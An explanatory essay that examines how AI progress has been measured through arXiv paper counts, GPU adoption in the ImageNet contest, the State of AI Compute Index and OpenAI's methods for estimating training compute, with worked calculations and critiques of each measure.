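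A gap of 90 articles is small enough that using a different database could reverse the ranking. Klinger and colleagues found that the United States had the largest share of deep-learning papers on arXiv, around a third. Schoeberl and colleagues found even larger differences between collections. At leading AI conferences since 2010, 45% of papers with known affiliations had an author at an American institution and 25% had one at a Chinese institution. In the much larger collection of all publications, which includes a Chinese database, the American share of AI papers was 13% to 14% and the Chinese share was 35% to 44%.

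None of these collections is clearly the best one to count. The conferences contain papers that reviewers in the field think are good, while the larger collection includes many papers that few people outside China read and some that deserve more readers.

Joint papers make it even less accurate to treat the two countries as separate teams. The US National Science Foundation cites a study by Allen (2019) in which more than half of China's AI papers had co-authors in other countries. If a paper counts for every country where it has an author, one written jointly in Beijing and California adds to both totals. The White House's second comparison counted only papers cited at least once, which is a weak test of quality because authors can cite themselves.

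The count did reflect real activity in China. Klinger and colleagues, using different data, found that China specialised in deep learning more than any other country they compared, and that it had already done so before 2012. It was reasonable to conclude in 2016 that Chinese researchers had taken up the subject early and in large numbers. But the count, which came from a search for two phrases, did not measure the importance of the work, so it could not show that China led the world in AI research.

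### Dean's chart and Moore's law

Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, used a paper count to make an argument about hardware. *Google AI Chief Jeff Dean’s ML System Architecture Blueprint* (Qiu, 2018) reports that he often pointed out that the growth of machine-learning papers on arXiv had surpassed Moore's law. According to *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (Dean, 2019), researchers posted more than 32 times as many papers in arXiv's machine-learning categories in 2018 as in 2009. A 32-fold increase over nine years is five doublings, or one every 1.8 years.

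Doubling every two years would have given a factor of about 23 over the same period, so papers did outgrow transistors, by a factor of 1.4. But this margin is small, and it depends heavily on the first year. Schoeberl and colleagues write that papers in the AI categories began to appear on arXiv only around 2010. Nesta's data go back to 2007, so that can't be literally true, but it suggests there were very few early papers. Growth from a tiny base is nearly always fast, so a chart that began in 2012 might have looked quite different.

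One of Dean's two conclusions was that the world needed chips designed for neural networks, because demand for computing was rising steeply just as ordinary processors had almost stopped getting faster. Google designs such chips and rents them to customers, so it had a commercial interest in the argument. The paper count adds little support, since a theoretical paper may need no more than a laptop and the chart doesn't show how much computing any of the papers used. Dean also cited the slowdown in general-purpose processors and OpenAI's chart of the compute behind large training runs, which were better evidence.

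His other use of the chart was more modest and, I think most readers would agree, more persuasive.

 

A chip takes 18 to 24 months to design and produce, and must then stay useful for at least three years to repay its cost, so its designers have to guess what researchers will be doing two to five years ahead. Dean reported that more than 100 new machine-learning papers were appearing every day, which made that guess harder. The number of papers is only a rough guide to how fast methods change, because many papers make small variations on the same idea, but it was good enough for this purpose.

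### What inflates the counts

The most obvious problem with counting arXiv papers is that use of the site has been growing. Nesta found that a little over half of the papers at the 2017 NIPS conference, one of the field's main meetings, were also on arXiv. If every author at such a conference posted there, the number of its papers on arXiv would rise by a factor of about 1.8, even if the amount of research stayed the same. Klinger and colleagues say the site's growing popularity may explain some of the geographical shifts in their data.

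Measuring shares instead of totals removes part of this effect, but it removes all of it only if every field adopts arXiv at the same pace. If vision researchers start posting their work sooner than database researchers, the share of vision papers rises even when both groups write as much as before.

The same work can appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a longer journal article, so anyone who merges databases has to find the duplicates. Schoeberl and colleagues removed them from a collection built from six sources. Duplicates are harder to find when titles change between versions, a problem that also made Nesta's matching difficult. Double counting can also happen within arXiv, where authors can give one paper several categories. The papers in Klinger and colleagues' data had nearly three categories each on average, so adding up category totals can count the same paper two or three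 times.

Paper counts also depend on incentives. Universities and companies consider publications when they hire and promote researchers, which gives researchers a reason to split one result into two papers or to write up a minor result. If this pressure grows, so does the number of papers. Counting only papers above a citation threshold helps little, because a field with more papers also produces more citations.

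### Paper counts in 2025 and 2026

BBVA Research (2025) found that computer science grew from under 10% of arXiv submissions in 2010 to nearly 50% in 2025, and that AI accounted for about 70% of computer science. That makes AI around a third of all submissions. BBVA Research dates the turn towards AI to about 2014, which agrees with Nesta's result.

The growth rate Dean described doesn't seem to have lasted. *AI Research Is Eating Itself* (2026), a blog post, reports 106,000 papers in four arXiv categories between January 2025 and March 2026, or about 235 a day. Doubling every two years from Dean's 100 a day in 2019 would have produced more than 700 a day. The four categories exclude computer vision, which makes the later figure too low for a fair comparison, but there would have to be twice as many vision papers as papers in the four categories combined to close the gap.

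The vocabulary has kept changing too. The fastest-rising topic in the blog post's data is "agents", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Shape of Code (2026), a blog on software engineering, found that 70% of new software-engineering papers on arXiv were about large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. A search for the White House's two phrases would probably miss many of these papers. Some of them may not belong in a count of AI research, though, because they are studies of programming that use a language model as a tool.

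Language models also make papers quicker to write. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, examined 1,121,912 preprints and published papers from January 2020 to September 2024 for signs of language model use. Help with wording doesn't make a result worthless, and it may let researchers with little English publish good work that they otherwise couldn't. But it reduces the effort each paper takes, so a rise in the paper count since 2023 is weaker evidence of more research than the same rise would have been in 2015.

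Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a training method that a company keeps to itself adds nothing to the count, however much it improves the company's systems. If the laboratories with the strongest systems publish less while everyone else publishes more, the number of papers can rise even though the papers cover less of the most important work.

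## What did GPU use in research show?

Counts of GPU use show fairly well how many researchers had adopted a kind of chip, but they are a poor measure of how much computing those researchers did, because a group with one GPU counts the same as a group with thousands. Between 2012 and 2019, the number of chips used in a notable ImageNet training run rose from two to about a thousand, and a count of users includes none of that growth.

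### NVIDIA's chart of 2015

A chart that NVIDIA published in August 2015 shows the winning ImageNet error falling as the number of entries that used GPUs each year rises. *Nvidia Ramps Up GPU Deep Learning Performance*, a trade-press article in The Next Platform, made the same comparison and remarked that NVIDIA was keen to point out the link because doing so would help sell its high-end cards.

NVIDIA (2014) reported in a press release that over 90% of the teams in the 2014 ImageNet contest used GPUs. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, 36 teams submitted 123 entries that year, so at least 33 teams were using GPUs two years after AlexNet.

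The green bars exaggerate the change because they count entries instead of teams. The ImageNet (2014) rules allowed each team to submit up to five algorithms per competition, and the average team made 3.4 entries. The contest was also growing. Park and colleagues counted 29 entries in 2012, so the bars could have risen about fourfold by 2014 even if the share of entries using GPUs had stayed the same. However, the two counts may not cover the same tasks.

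NVIDIA also influenced the numbers it was charting. By August 2015 it had spent two years providing hardware to teams that needed GPUs. In July 2014, a month before the deadline, an announcement on the contest's website offered participants high-end GPUs or time on NVIDIA's own cluster. For 2015 the offer was free use of cloud servers with four GPUs each. Some of the rise may therefore reflect free hardware. The effect in 2014 was probably modest, because the offer came too late to shape most entries.

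The lowest point on the red line is GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, and it fits NVIDIA's argument least well. NVIDIA's post says that Google's team trained this network within a week on a small number of high-end GPUs. But *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy et al., 2014), the paper on GoogLeNet, says that the team used only ordinary processors (CPUs), and gives a week on a few GPUs as a rough estimate of what would be possible. NVIDIA's own press release said that three of the four winners in 2014 used GPUs, which is consistent with GoogLeNet having been trained without them.

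### Did GPUs cause the fall in error?

Teams changed their chips and their methods at the same time, so the chart can't separate the effects of the two. AlexNet won the contest using both GPUs and convolutional networks, and other teams soon adopted both. KubeDojo's *The ImageNet Smash*, a web chapter on AlexNet's victory, says that almost all teams used convolutional networks in 2014. The contest had few convolutional networks trained on CPUs and few older methods running on GPUs, and one would want many of both to separate the effects.

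A GPU does the same additions and multiplications as a CPU, but faster, so the same network with the same training reaches about the same error in less time. GPUs could reduce the error only by making bigger networks, longer training or more experiments practical.

How much this mattered depends on how much faster GPUs made training. NVIDIA claimed in its press release that its software made training up to 10 times faster than on CPUs alone. Rob Fergus of New York University put the gain at 50 times, according to *How GPUs Help Computers Understand What They're Seeing*, an Edge AI and Vision Alliance report from an NVIDIA conference. The report attributes the sharp fall in error in 2012 to this extra speed.

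AlexNet's training run of five to six days would have taken 50 to 60 days on CPUs at a tenth of the speed, or 250 to 300 days at a fiftieth. In 2015, teams had roughly three months between the release of the data and the deadline. A team with only CPUs could have finished one run in that time at the faster of these speeds, with no chance to learn from it and try again, and couldn't have finished any at the slower speed.

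These comparisons assume a modest number of CPUs. Coates and colleagues showed in 2013 that three servers with four GPUs each could rival a cluster of 1,000 machines that Google had used. A company with a cluster that large could do without GPUs, as Google did in 2014, but a university group usually couldn't. GPUs seem to have been close to necessary for AlexNet and for most small teams, but researchers also had to design networks that could use the extra operations.

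By 2014 nearly all teams already used GPUs, yet the winning error kept falling until the contest ended. Further adoption of GPUs can explain very little of that decline, but the number of chips each team used could still grow.

### The race to train faster

Using several GPUs for one network was still unusual in 2015. The Next Platform reported that researchers had until then divided the work among GPUs by hand, and that new NVIDIA software could do this automatically for up to four GPUs. It guessed that few people had eight GPUs in one machine.

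The article also gives an example from Flickr, Yahoo's photo site, where training a network to label pictures took 16 days on one GPU and 5 days on four. Training was about three times as fast with four GPUs, but it used 20 days of GPU time instead of 16 because the GPUs spent some of that time exchanging results.

Two years later Facebook was using 256 GPUs. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), Goyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of the 2015 ImageNet winner, in one hour. A larger batch made this possible. A batch is the group of images a program processes before it adjusts the network's parameters.

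Each GPU holds a full copy of the network, processes a share of each batch, and calculates how the parameters should change based on those images. The GPUs then average these changes and apply the same update to every copy. A usual batch at the time was 256 images, so each of Facebook's GPUs would have processed only one image per batch and spent much of its time exchanging results. Goyal and colleagues used batches of 8,192 images, or 32 per GPU.

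A drawback of larger batches is that the program makes fewer corrections. One pass through ImageNet's training images takes about 5,000 corrections with batches of 256, but only about 156 with batches of 8,192. Networks trained with very large batches had tended to be less accurate. Goyal and colleagues compensated by making each correction larger in proportion to the batch size, so corrections were 32 times as large with batches of 8,192. They started with smaller corrections and increased them over the first five passes, because a new network changes quickly and large corrections can disrupt training. The final top-1 error was 23.7%, almost the same as with small batches, but it rose when they made the batches even larger.

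Training for one hour on 256 GPUs took about as many operations as training for about 29 hours on 8, because the network went through the same images the same number of times. The larger system was 29 times faster, about 90% of the ideal 32, so the total GPU time rose from about 230 GPU-hours to 256.

Other groups soon beat Facebook's time. According to the 2018 AI Index, the record time for training an accurate ImageNet network fell from about an hour in June 2017 to about four minutes in November 2018. Late in that period, researchers at Sony reported training ResNet-50 in 224 seconds, 16 times faster than Facebook. They used 2,176 GPUs, 8.5 times as many as Facebook, so newer chips and better software account for only the remaining factor of about 1.9. Sony's network was also slightly less accurate, labelling about 75% of the images correctly with one guess, compared with a little over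 76% for Facebook's.

The AI Index's chart mainly measured how many chips the best-equipped groups could get to work together. It showed no gain in accuracy, and only a small part of the fall in time came from greater efficiency. The race still mattered to researchers, because someone who gets an answer in minutes can try many more ideas in a week.

### Counting in chip-days

Multiplying the number of chips by the number of days gives a better measure of the size of a training run than either number alone.

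chip-days = number of chips × days of training

The figures for NoisyStudent and ResNeXt-101, another image classifier, come from Thompson and colleagues.

| Network | Chips | Training time | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 2 GPUs | 5 to 6 days | 10 to 12 |
| ResNet-50 at Facebook (2017) | 256 GPUs | 1 hour | about 11 |
| ResNeXt-101 (2017) | 8 GPUs | more than 10 days | more than 80 |
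| NoisyStudent (2019) | about 1,000 TPUs | 6 days | about 6,000 |

Facebook used 128 times as many chips as AlexNet's team, but the same number of chip-days. ResNeXt-101 used far fewer chips than Facebook's run, but at least seven times as many chip-days.

From AlexNet to NoisyStudent the number of chip-days grew about 545-fold in seven years, which is a doubling every nine months or so. The true growth in compute was faster, because a chip did far more in a day in 2019 than in 2012. The two kinds of growth multiply:

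growth in compute = growth in chip-days × growth in speed per chip

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that peak speed doubled every 2.3 years across 47 chips used for machine learning. At that rate, chips become about 8 times faster in seven years. With that speedup included, compute would have grown about 4,500-fold instead of 545-fold, doubling about every 7 months.

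Epoch AI's rate compares speeds within one number format, so it leaves out the gain from newer chips that can use 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. The shorter numbers are less precise but much quicker to multiply, and Epoch AI found that the switch gave a further tenfold gain on circuits designed for it. If NoisyStudent's chips had the whole gain and AlexNet's had none, compute grew about 45,000-fold and doubled every five to six months. All of these figures assume that both programs used the same share of their chips' peak speed.

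The tenfold gain belongs in a count of operations, because researchers did run more of them, but it is less suitable for predicting future chips, since number formats can't keep shrinking. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises "Huang's law", a claim about GPU progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive, for mixing formats from 16 bits down to 4. The paper's own estimate of progress is little more than half as large.

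Even the number of chips can be ambiguous. NVIDIA's K80 card contains two GPUs, so the two-card servers NVIDIA lent in 2015 had four GPUs each. A reader who takes "two K80s" in a paper to mean two GPUs will count half the actual number.

### The Compute Index

The State of AI Report, a yearly review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, revived the counting of hardware users in 2022 with its Compute Index. For the index, Zeta Alpha, a company that makes a search engine for research papers, looks for the names of particular chips in openly available AI papers and counts them for each year. According to Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024*, the NVIDIA count covers chips ranging from data-centre GPUs to gaming cards and Jetson, a small computer for robots and other devices.

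The title of that article overstates the data. The 91% is NVIDIA's share of the chip use that the index found, so it excludes every paper that names no chip, including pure theory papers and papers whose authors didn't mention their hardware.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)* (2025) put the 2024 total at nearly 49,000 papers, 58% more than in 2023. It projected a fall to 43,300 in 2025, which would be the first in six years. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) compared its new projection with the final 2025 counts. The growth rates it gives imply a 2025 total of about 44,570.

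| | 2024 | 2025, projected in June 2025 | 2025, final | 2026, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tracked chips | nearly 49,000 | 43,300 | about 44,570 | 49,339 |
| NVIDIA | 44,389 | 38,735 | about 40,320 | 44,715 |
| NVIDIA's share | 91% | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| AMD | 264 | roughly 500 | 251 | 472 |

The fall in 2025 was about 9%, slightly smaller than the 11% expected. Air Street Press now calls it "a pause, not a rollover", based on a projection from papers published up to 1 June 2026. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) has since added papers up to 1 September, but its total for 2026 still includes a prediction for the rest of the year.

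The projection for the whole field was only 3% too low, but the one for AMD, a rival chipmaker, was far off. In June 2025 Air Street Press projected that the number of papers using AMD chips would grow by nearly 100% that year, but the final count was slightly below that of 2024. The 2026 projection again shows AMD use almost doubling, and the earlier error is a good reason to wait for the final figure. The count for Google's TPUs also looks odd. The number of papers using them grew by almost 1,000% in 2024, to 1,702, and then declined slightly. Researchers don't usually change hardware that suddenly, so a change in how the search recognised TPUs seems at least as likely as a real increase in use.

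The 49,000 figure may also count some papers more than once. The 2025 update uses the word "papers", but the 2026 update uses "chip-citation counts", which may count a study twice if it uses two kinds of chip. For a separate analysis of research topics, Air Street Press had 6,356 papers from the first five months of 2025, while the projected rate for the year implies about 18,000 for those five months. Double counting could explain some of the gap, though the topic analysis may have covered fewer papers.

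### Why a mention is a weak measure of use

Researchers may name a chip in a paper because they trained a network on it, ran a finished network on it, or tested its speed. In the 2025 topic analysis, robotics was almost 20 percentage points more common among papers that named Jetson than in the whole collection, and a robot's onboard computer mostly runs networks trained elsewhere. Apple's chips overtook AMD's in the index, which Air Street Press attributes to people running models on their own computers. Almost all the papers that use chips from startups have an author who works for the startup, so they are weak evidence that anyone else has adopted the chips.

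Many researchers rent computing or use a model that a company runs. They may not know which chip did the work, and Air Street Press thinks they are less likely to name one. Reporting is patchy even among people who release their models openly. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026), from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, looked for the training hardware of the site's 4,000 most-downloaded models. It searched the models' description pages, code and papers, and also looked for indirect signs such as the use of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system.

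The companies that do the most computing publish the least about it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the largest developers no longer disclose how they train their models. It puts NVIDIA's share of the world's AI computing at a little over 60%, whereas NVIDIA's share of mentions in the Compute Index is about 91%. Google relies heavily on its own TPUs, and Air Street Press expects mentions of them to fall by 7% in 2026.

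In Epoch AI's collection of highly cited or record-setting models, developers used NVIDIA's A100 for 85 models, its older V100 for 68 and Google's TPU v3 for 44. By contrast, TPUs made up only about 3.5% of the chips that researchers named in papers in 2024. The two counts cover different years, but a gap this wide suggests that TPUs matter much more in leading models than in the average paper. Epoch AI's count is biased too, because it can include only models whose developers revealed the hardware.

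The Compute Index also charts large GPU clusters, where the most-cited chip is not the most common one. The A100, which NVIDIA launched in 2020, is projected to remain the most-cited chip in 2026, with 15,327 mentions against 9,823 for the newer H100 and H200. But the clusters that Air Street Press tracks contain about 461,000 GPUs of the newer generation and only about 41,000 A100s. A single site, xAI's Colossus 1, has 200,000 of the newer GPUs.

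Air Street Press regards chip use in research papers as a leading indicator for the wider industry. That may be true for ordinary businesses that adopt what researchers already use. But chip use in papers seems to lag behind the largest developers, because the H100s and H200s that companies installed in 2024 and 2025 are only now appearing in large numbers of papers.

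## How was the compute behind a single model estimated?

OpenAI used two methods to estimate how much arithmetic went into training a model. One starts from the design of the network, and the other from the chips that trained it and how long they ran. Both take only a few multiplications. The estimates are accurate enough to show growth over five orders of magnitude, but less reliable for comparing two particular systems. The growth rate also depends on which systems one includes.

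### The post of May 2018

OpenAI published *AI and compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, on 16 May 2018. They tracked compute per model instead of data-centre capacity partly because, at the time, adding chips to a single training run stopped helping beyond a certain number. A company might own thousands of chips and be unable to use most of them to train one network.

To appear on the chart, a system had to be relatively well known, have used a lot of compute for its time, and have enough information available for an estimate. Sevilla and colleagues count 15 systems in the analysis. Because of the compute criterion, the chart tracks the largest known training runs rather than typical ones. However, OpenAI applied this criterion loosely. It included DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, even though DQN came after AlexNet and used about 200 times less compute.

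The headline result is that compute grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which implies that AlphaGo Zero used at least 1,600 petaflop/s-days. The appendix shows the calculations for many of the estimates but not for AlphaGo Zero's, although the headline result depends on it.

OpenAI divided the history into four periods:

| Period | Hardware in the largest runs | Petaflop/s-days |
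|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | GPUs uncommon in machine learning | None given |
| 2012 to 2014 | 1 to 8 GPUs, each with a peak of 1 to 2 trillion FLOP/s | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 10 to 100 GPUs, each with a peak of 5 to 10 trillion FLOP/s | 0.1 to 10 |
| 2016 to 2017 | Larger systems, including TPUs, with faster connections between chips | None given |

Compute grows 10,000-fold from the bottom of the 2012 to 2014 range to the top of the next one. The number of chips accounts for a factor of 100 and their speed for a factor of 10. The remaining factor of 10 must come from longer runs, about a month instead of three days. This fits OpenAI's view that the growth came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

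After 2016, new methods made it easier to split the work across many chips. One was the use of very large batches. Another was architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate networks to find a good design, and each candidate can have its own chip. A third was expert iteration, used by AlphaGo Zero, in which a program plays huge numbers of games with the help of a search through possible moves, then trains on the results. Many machines can play these games at the same time.

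OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. It believed that the largest runs used hardware costing less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". But if prices and the length of runs had stayed the same, tenfold growth each year would have raised the price of a $5 million system to $1 trillion in a little over five years.

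### Counting the operations

The more accurate method, when a paper gives enough detail, is to count the arithmetic directly:

compute = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × number of examples × passes over the data

A forward pass runs an input through the network to produce an output. Nearly all its arithmetic is multiply-adds, in which the program multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. Each multiply-add counts as two FLOP, which is why there is a factor of 2.

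Whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two is a common source of mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some software counts it as one, while chipmakers usually count it as two when they state a chip's peak speed. OpenAI's appendix labels AlexNet's 0.75 billion multiply-adds "0.75 GFLOPS" and then doubles the figure.

The factor of 3 accounts for the backward pass, in which the program goes back through the layers after the forward pass to work out how to change the weights. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) explains why the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward one. For each layer, the program has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which it uses to continue to the layer before. Each calculation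 takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so one forward and one backward pass together take three times as many as a forward pass alone.

Epoch AI checked this ratio on a simple network. The backward pass took twice as many operations as the forward pass in every layer except the first, where the two were equal because there is no earlier layer to pass gradients back to. The first layer is usually a small part of the total in a deep network, so the two passes together take about three times as many operations as the forward pass alone.

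For AlexNet, the calculation is:

0.75 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million images × 90 passes = 4.86 × 10^17 FLOP

Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI printed the same factors but reported 0.0054, presumably because it had rounded some of them.

Each of AlexNet's 60 million parameters is used in about 12 multiply-adds per image on average, because a convolutional network reuses its weights across the image. In most language models, each parameter is used in about one multiply-add per token (a word or part of a word). The formula then shortens to 6 × parameters × tokens, so an analyst can estimate a model's training compute from only its parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on.

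### Working back from the hardware

Some papers describe their computers better than their networks. For these, OpenAI estimated compute from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

AlexNet's two GPUs were GTX 580s, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.00158 petaflop/s. With 5.5 days as the training time, the middle of the reported range, the answer comes out directly in petaflop/s-days:

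2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 = 0.0057

OpenAI rounded an intermediate step and published 0.0058. Uncertainty about the training time affects the estimate more than the choice between the two methods does, since five days would give 0.0052 and six days 0.0063.

Utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a program achieves, is the one factor that papers rarely report. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, based on its own experience. A chip falls short of its peak because it has to wait for data from memory or other chips, and because some work doesn't divide evenly among its circuits.

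Peak speed can be a misleading guide to how fast hardware runs a model. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that the finished network translated 2.3 times faster on a pair of CPUs than on a GPU, although the CPUs had only somewhat more than two-thirds of the GPU's peak speed. One reason was that the GPU had to exchange data with the rest of the machine at every step. The comparison covered translation and not training, where GPUs usually do much better.

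Later measurements suggest that 33% was a sensible guess. Epoch AI trained various networks on a single GPU and found that most had a utilisation between 30% and 75%. Work spread over many chips tends to be less efficient. Epoch AI cites 25% for GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, and 43% to 52% for a team trying to maximise utilisation. For these figures, assuming 33% would give an error of a factor of 2.3 at most.

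Analysts also have to use the hardware's peak speed for the number format the model was trained in. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, gives the example of MedBERT, which trained for a week on one GPU. Its developers didn't report the format, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

### How well the methods agree

OpenAI used operation counts for most of the papers, and calculated both estimates wherever it could. In most cases it also checked with the papers' authors. The appendix gives both figures for five systems:

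| System | Operation count, petaflop/s-days | Hardware estimate, petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq, a translation network | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 |

The two estimates never differ by more than a factor of about 1.4, but some of this agreement is weaker than it looks. For Deep Speech 2, OpenAI assumed 50% utilisation; with the usual 33%, the hardware estimate would have been about half the operation count. The factors printed for Seq2Seq multiply to about 0.13, not 0.085. Both discrepancies are within OpenAI's claimed margin of a factor of 2 or 3.

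OpenAI's estimate for the Transformer can be checked against two others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Attention Is All You Need* that their larger model took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.27 petaflop/s-days, on eight GPUs over three and a half days. OpenAI's figure was 0.089 petaflop/s-days, a third of that. Different assumptions about utilisation seem to explain the whole gap, because the higher figure implies that each GPU performed 9.5 trillion operations per second throughout, close to its peak speed. Epoch AI counted the operations and got 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.081 petaflop/s-days, so OpenAI's estimate was probably the better one.

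Both methods are still in use. Epoch AI prefers to count operations because this avoids guessing the utilisation. It calls an estimate "confident" if it is 90% sure that the true value lies within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. GPT-4's estimate is "speculative" because it rests on second-hand reports about the model's training.

Compute is much easier to estimate for open projects. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model with 70 billion parameters, includes the short program that its developers used to count operations layer by layer. The total was 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about 14 million times AlexNet's.

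When a company reveals almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from its test scores, based on how much compute other models needed to score as well. Epoch AI warns analysts not to use these estimates to study how compute affects scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

### What counts as one training run

Neural Architecture Search shows that the size of a training run depends partly on what counts as one run. OpenAI's figure of 22 petaflop/s-days covers 12,800 networks, each of which needed only about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, less than a third of AlexNet's total. Counting them all is reasonable because the researchers were testing the search itself. But OpenAI left out ensembles, although they also consist of several networks.

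The estimates also leave out most trial and error. The Transformer figure covers the final run, but Vaswani and colleagues credit one co-author with tuning and evaluating "countless model variants". A research project can therefore use far more compute than its best-known model, and the ratio probably differs a lot between projects.

### The translation estimate

The boldest assumption on the list concerns Google's translation system. The published research model trained on 96 K80 GPUs for nine days, by OpenAI's account, which gives:

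96 × 0.0085 × 9 × 0.33 = about 2.4 petaflop/s-days

But OpenAI wanted the compute for the production version, which Google used in its public translation service. That model had used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but had gone through it once instead of ten times, so it had processed 10 to 100 times as many examples. OpenAI took a middle value, the square root of 10 × 100, or about 32.

The geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, is the sensible midpoint when it is unclear how many times larger something is. It is a factor of about 3.2 from either end of the range, whereas the ordinary average, 55, is within a factor of two of the top. Multiplying by 32 raises the estimate to about 77 petaflop/s-days, and OpenAI published 79. Even if every other number were exact, the range of 10 to 100 would put the total anywhere from 24 to 240. The calculation also assumes that the production model needed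 as much arithmetic per example as the research model.

The GPU count adds another uncertainty. The speed OpenAI used for a K80 is about twice the speed it used for the K40, a related card with one GPU, so the K80 figure must be for a whole card, which has two GPUs. If Google's 96 GPUs were individual GPUs rather than whole cards, the estimate is twice as high as it should be.

OpenAI relied on the translation figure when it estimated that the production system used almost 900 times as much compute as the Transformer. Vaswani and colleagues instead compared the Transformer with the research version, for translation from English to French, and their figures differ by a factor of about six. The Transformer used less compute in both comparisons, but most of the 900-fold gap comes from the extra data Google used in production.

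### Why errors matter less than the choice of models

As with paper counts, an error of the same proportion in every estimate doesn't change the growth rate. If true utilisation had always been 50%, for example, correcting the hardware estimates would move their line up the chart without making it steeper.

Independent errors affect the slope, but they partly cancel out. Suppose 15 estimates are evenly spaced over five years and each is typically wrong by a factor of three, the pessimistic end of OpenAI's range. The standard error of the slope would then be 7% to 8%, or about a quarter of a month on a doubling time of 3.4 months.

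The choice of models can matter much more. From AlexNet to the production version of Google's translation system, compute doubled about every 3.5 months over four years. Using the research version instead gives a doubling time of 5.5 months. From AlexNet to ResNet, which won the ImageNet contest three years later with 0.117 petaflop/s-days, compute doubled only about every eight months. Starting from DQN instead of AlexNet would increase the 300,000-fold growth to about 60 million-fold.

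A line fitted to all 15 systems is more stable than a comparison of any two, but 15 is a small sample, and the largest runs near the end of the period strongly influence the slope. Those runs were also unusual. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned board games by playing against themselves, so their developers could generate as much training data as their computing resources allowed, which is not true of labelled photographs. Sevilla and colleagues later argued that the post had mixed two separate trends.

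### Important results that used little compute

OpenAI attached a list of influential papers that had needed only modest compute. The last column here compares them with AlexNet at 0.0056 petaflop/s-days.

| Result | Date | Petaflop/s-days | Compared with AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers | October 2013 | under 0.00045 | under a twelfth |
| Variational autoencoders, a way to generate new data | December 2013 | under 0.0000055 | about a thousandth at most |
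| GANs, which generate images by setting two networks against each other | June 2014 | under 0.006 | about the same at most |
| *Learning to Align and Translate*, an early use of attention | September 2014 | 0.018 | 3 times |
| Adam, a method for adjusting weights during training | December 2014 | under 0.0007 | about an eighth at most |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 0.089 | 16 times |

These figures are less certain than the ones on the chart, because OpenAI used only one method for each. But if compute had grown tenfold each year after AlexNet, the largest runs of mid-2017 would have taken about 300 petaflop/s-days, over 3,000 times as much as the Transformer, which is too large a gap for errors to explain.

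The list is a serious objection to reading the chart as evidence that important research needs enormous computers. These papers are missing because the chart includes only systems that used a lot of compute. A chart of the most influential ideas of the same years would look very different.

It is a weaker objection to the view that compute matters for performance, because researchers can test a new idea on a small model and then use it in much larger ones. Several items on the list became parts of later systems. Vaswani and colleagues trained the Transformer with Adam and built it entirely around attention, a technique that lets a program weigh which parts of a sentence bear on each word. Training the largest models based on the Transformer takes much more compute than inventing it did.

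### The corrected comparison with Moore's law

OpenAI's post originally compared its trend with a version of Moore's law in which computing power doubles every 18 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published a day later, preserves the original wording, in which compute in the largest runs was doubling every 3.5 months and had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, compared with only 12-fold at the pace of Moore's law. OpenAI later changed the doubling time for Moore's law to two years and the 12-fold growth to 7-fold.

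The correction strengthened the contrast without changing the conclusion. Compute had outgrown Moore's law by a factor of about 25,000 on the old figures and 43,000 on the new ones. The change from 3.5 to 3.4 months was only rounding, because the original chart's caption gave 3.43. The Moore's law factors of 12 and 7 both fit a period of about five and a half years, up to the date of the post. Over the five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a two-year doubling gives a factor of just under 6.

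### The addendum of 2019

In 2019 OpenAI published an addendum that extended the series back to 1959 and the perceptron, an early neural network. Sevilla and colleagues credit the addendum to Sastry and others, and count ten added papers. The papers describe systems including NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text; TD-Gammon, which played backgammon; and LeNet-5, which read handwritten characters.

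Compute in these older systems doubled about every two years, close to the pace of Moore's law, and the trend of doubling every 3.4 months began around 2012. OpenAI thought the change probably reflected both limits on how much compute these projects could use and how much people were willing to spend. It suggested that policymakers consider more funding for academic research, since some kinds of AI work were becoming expensive.

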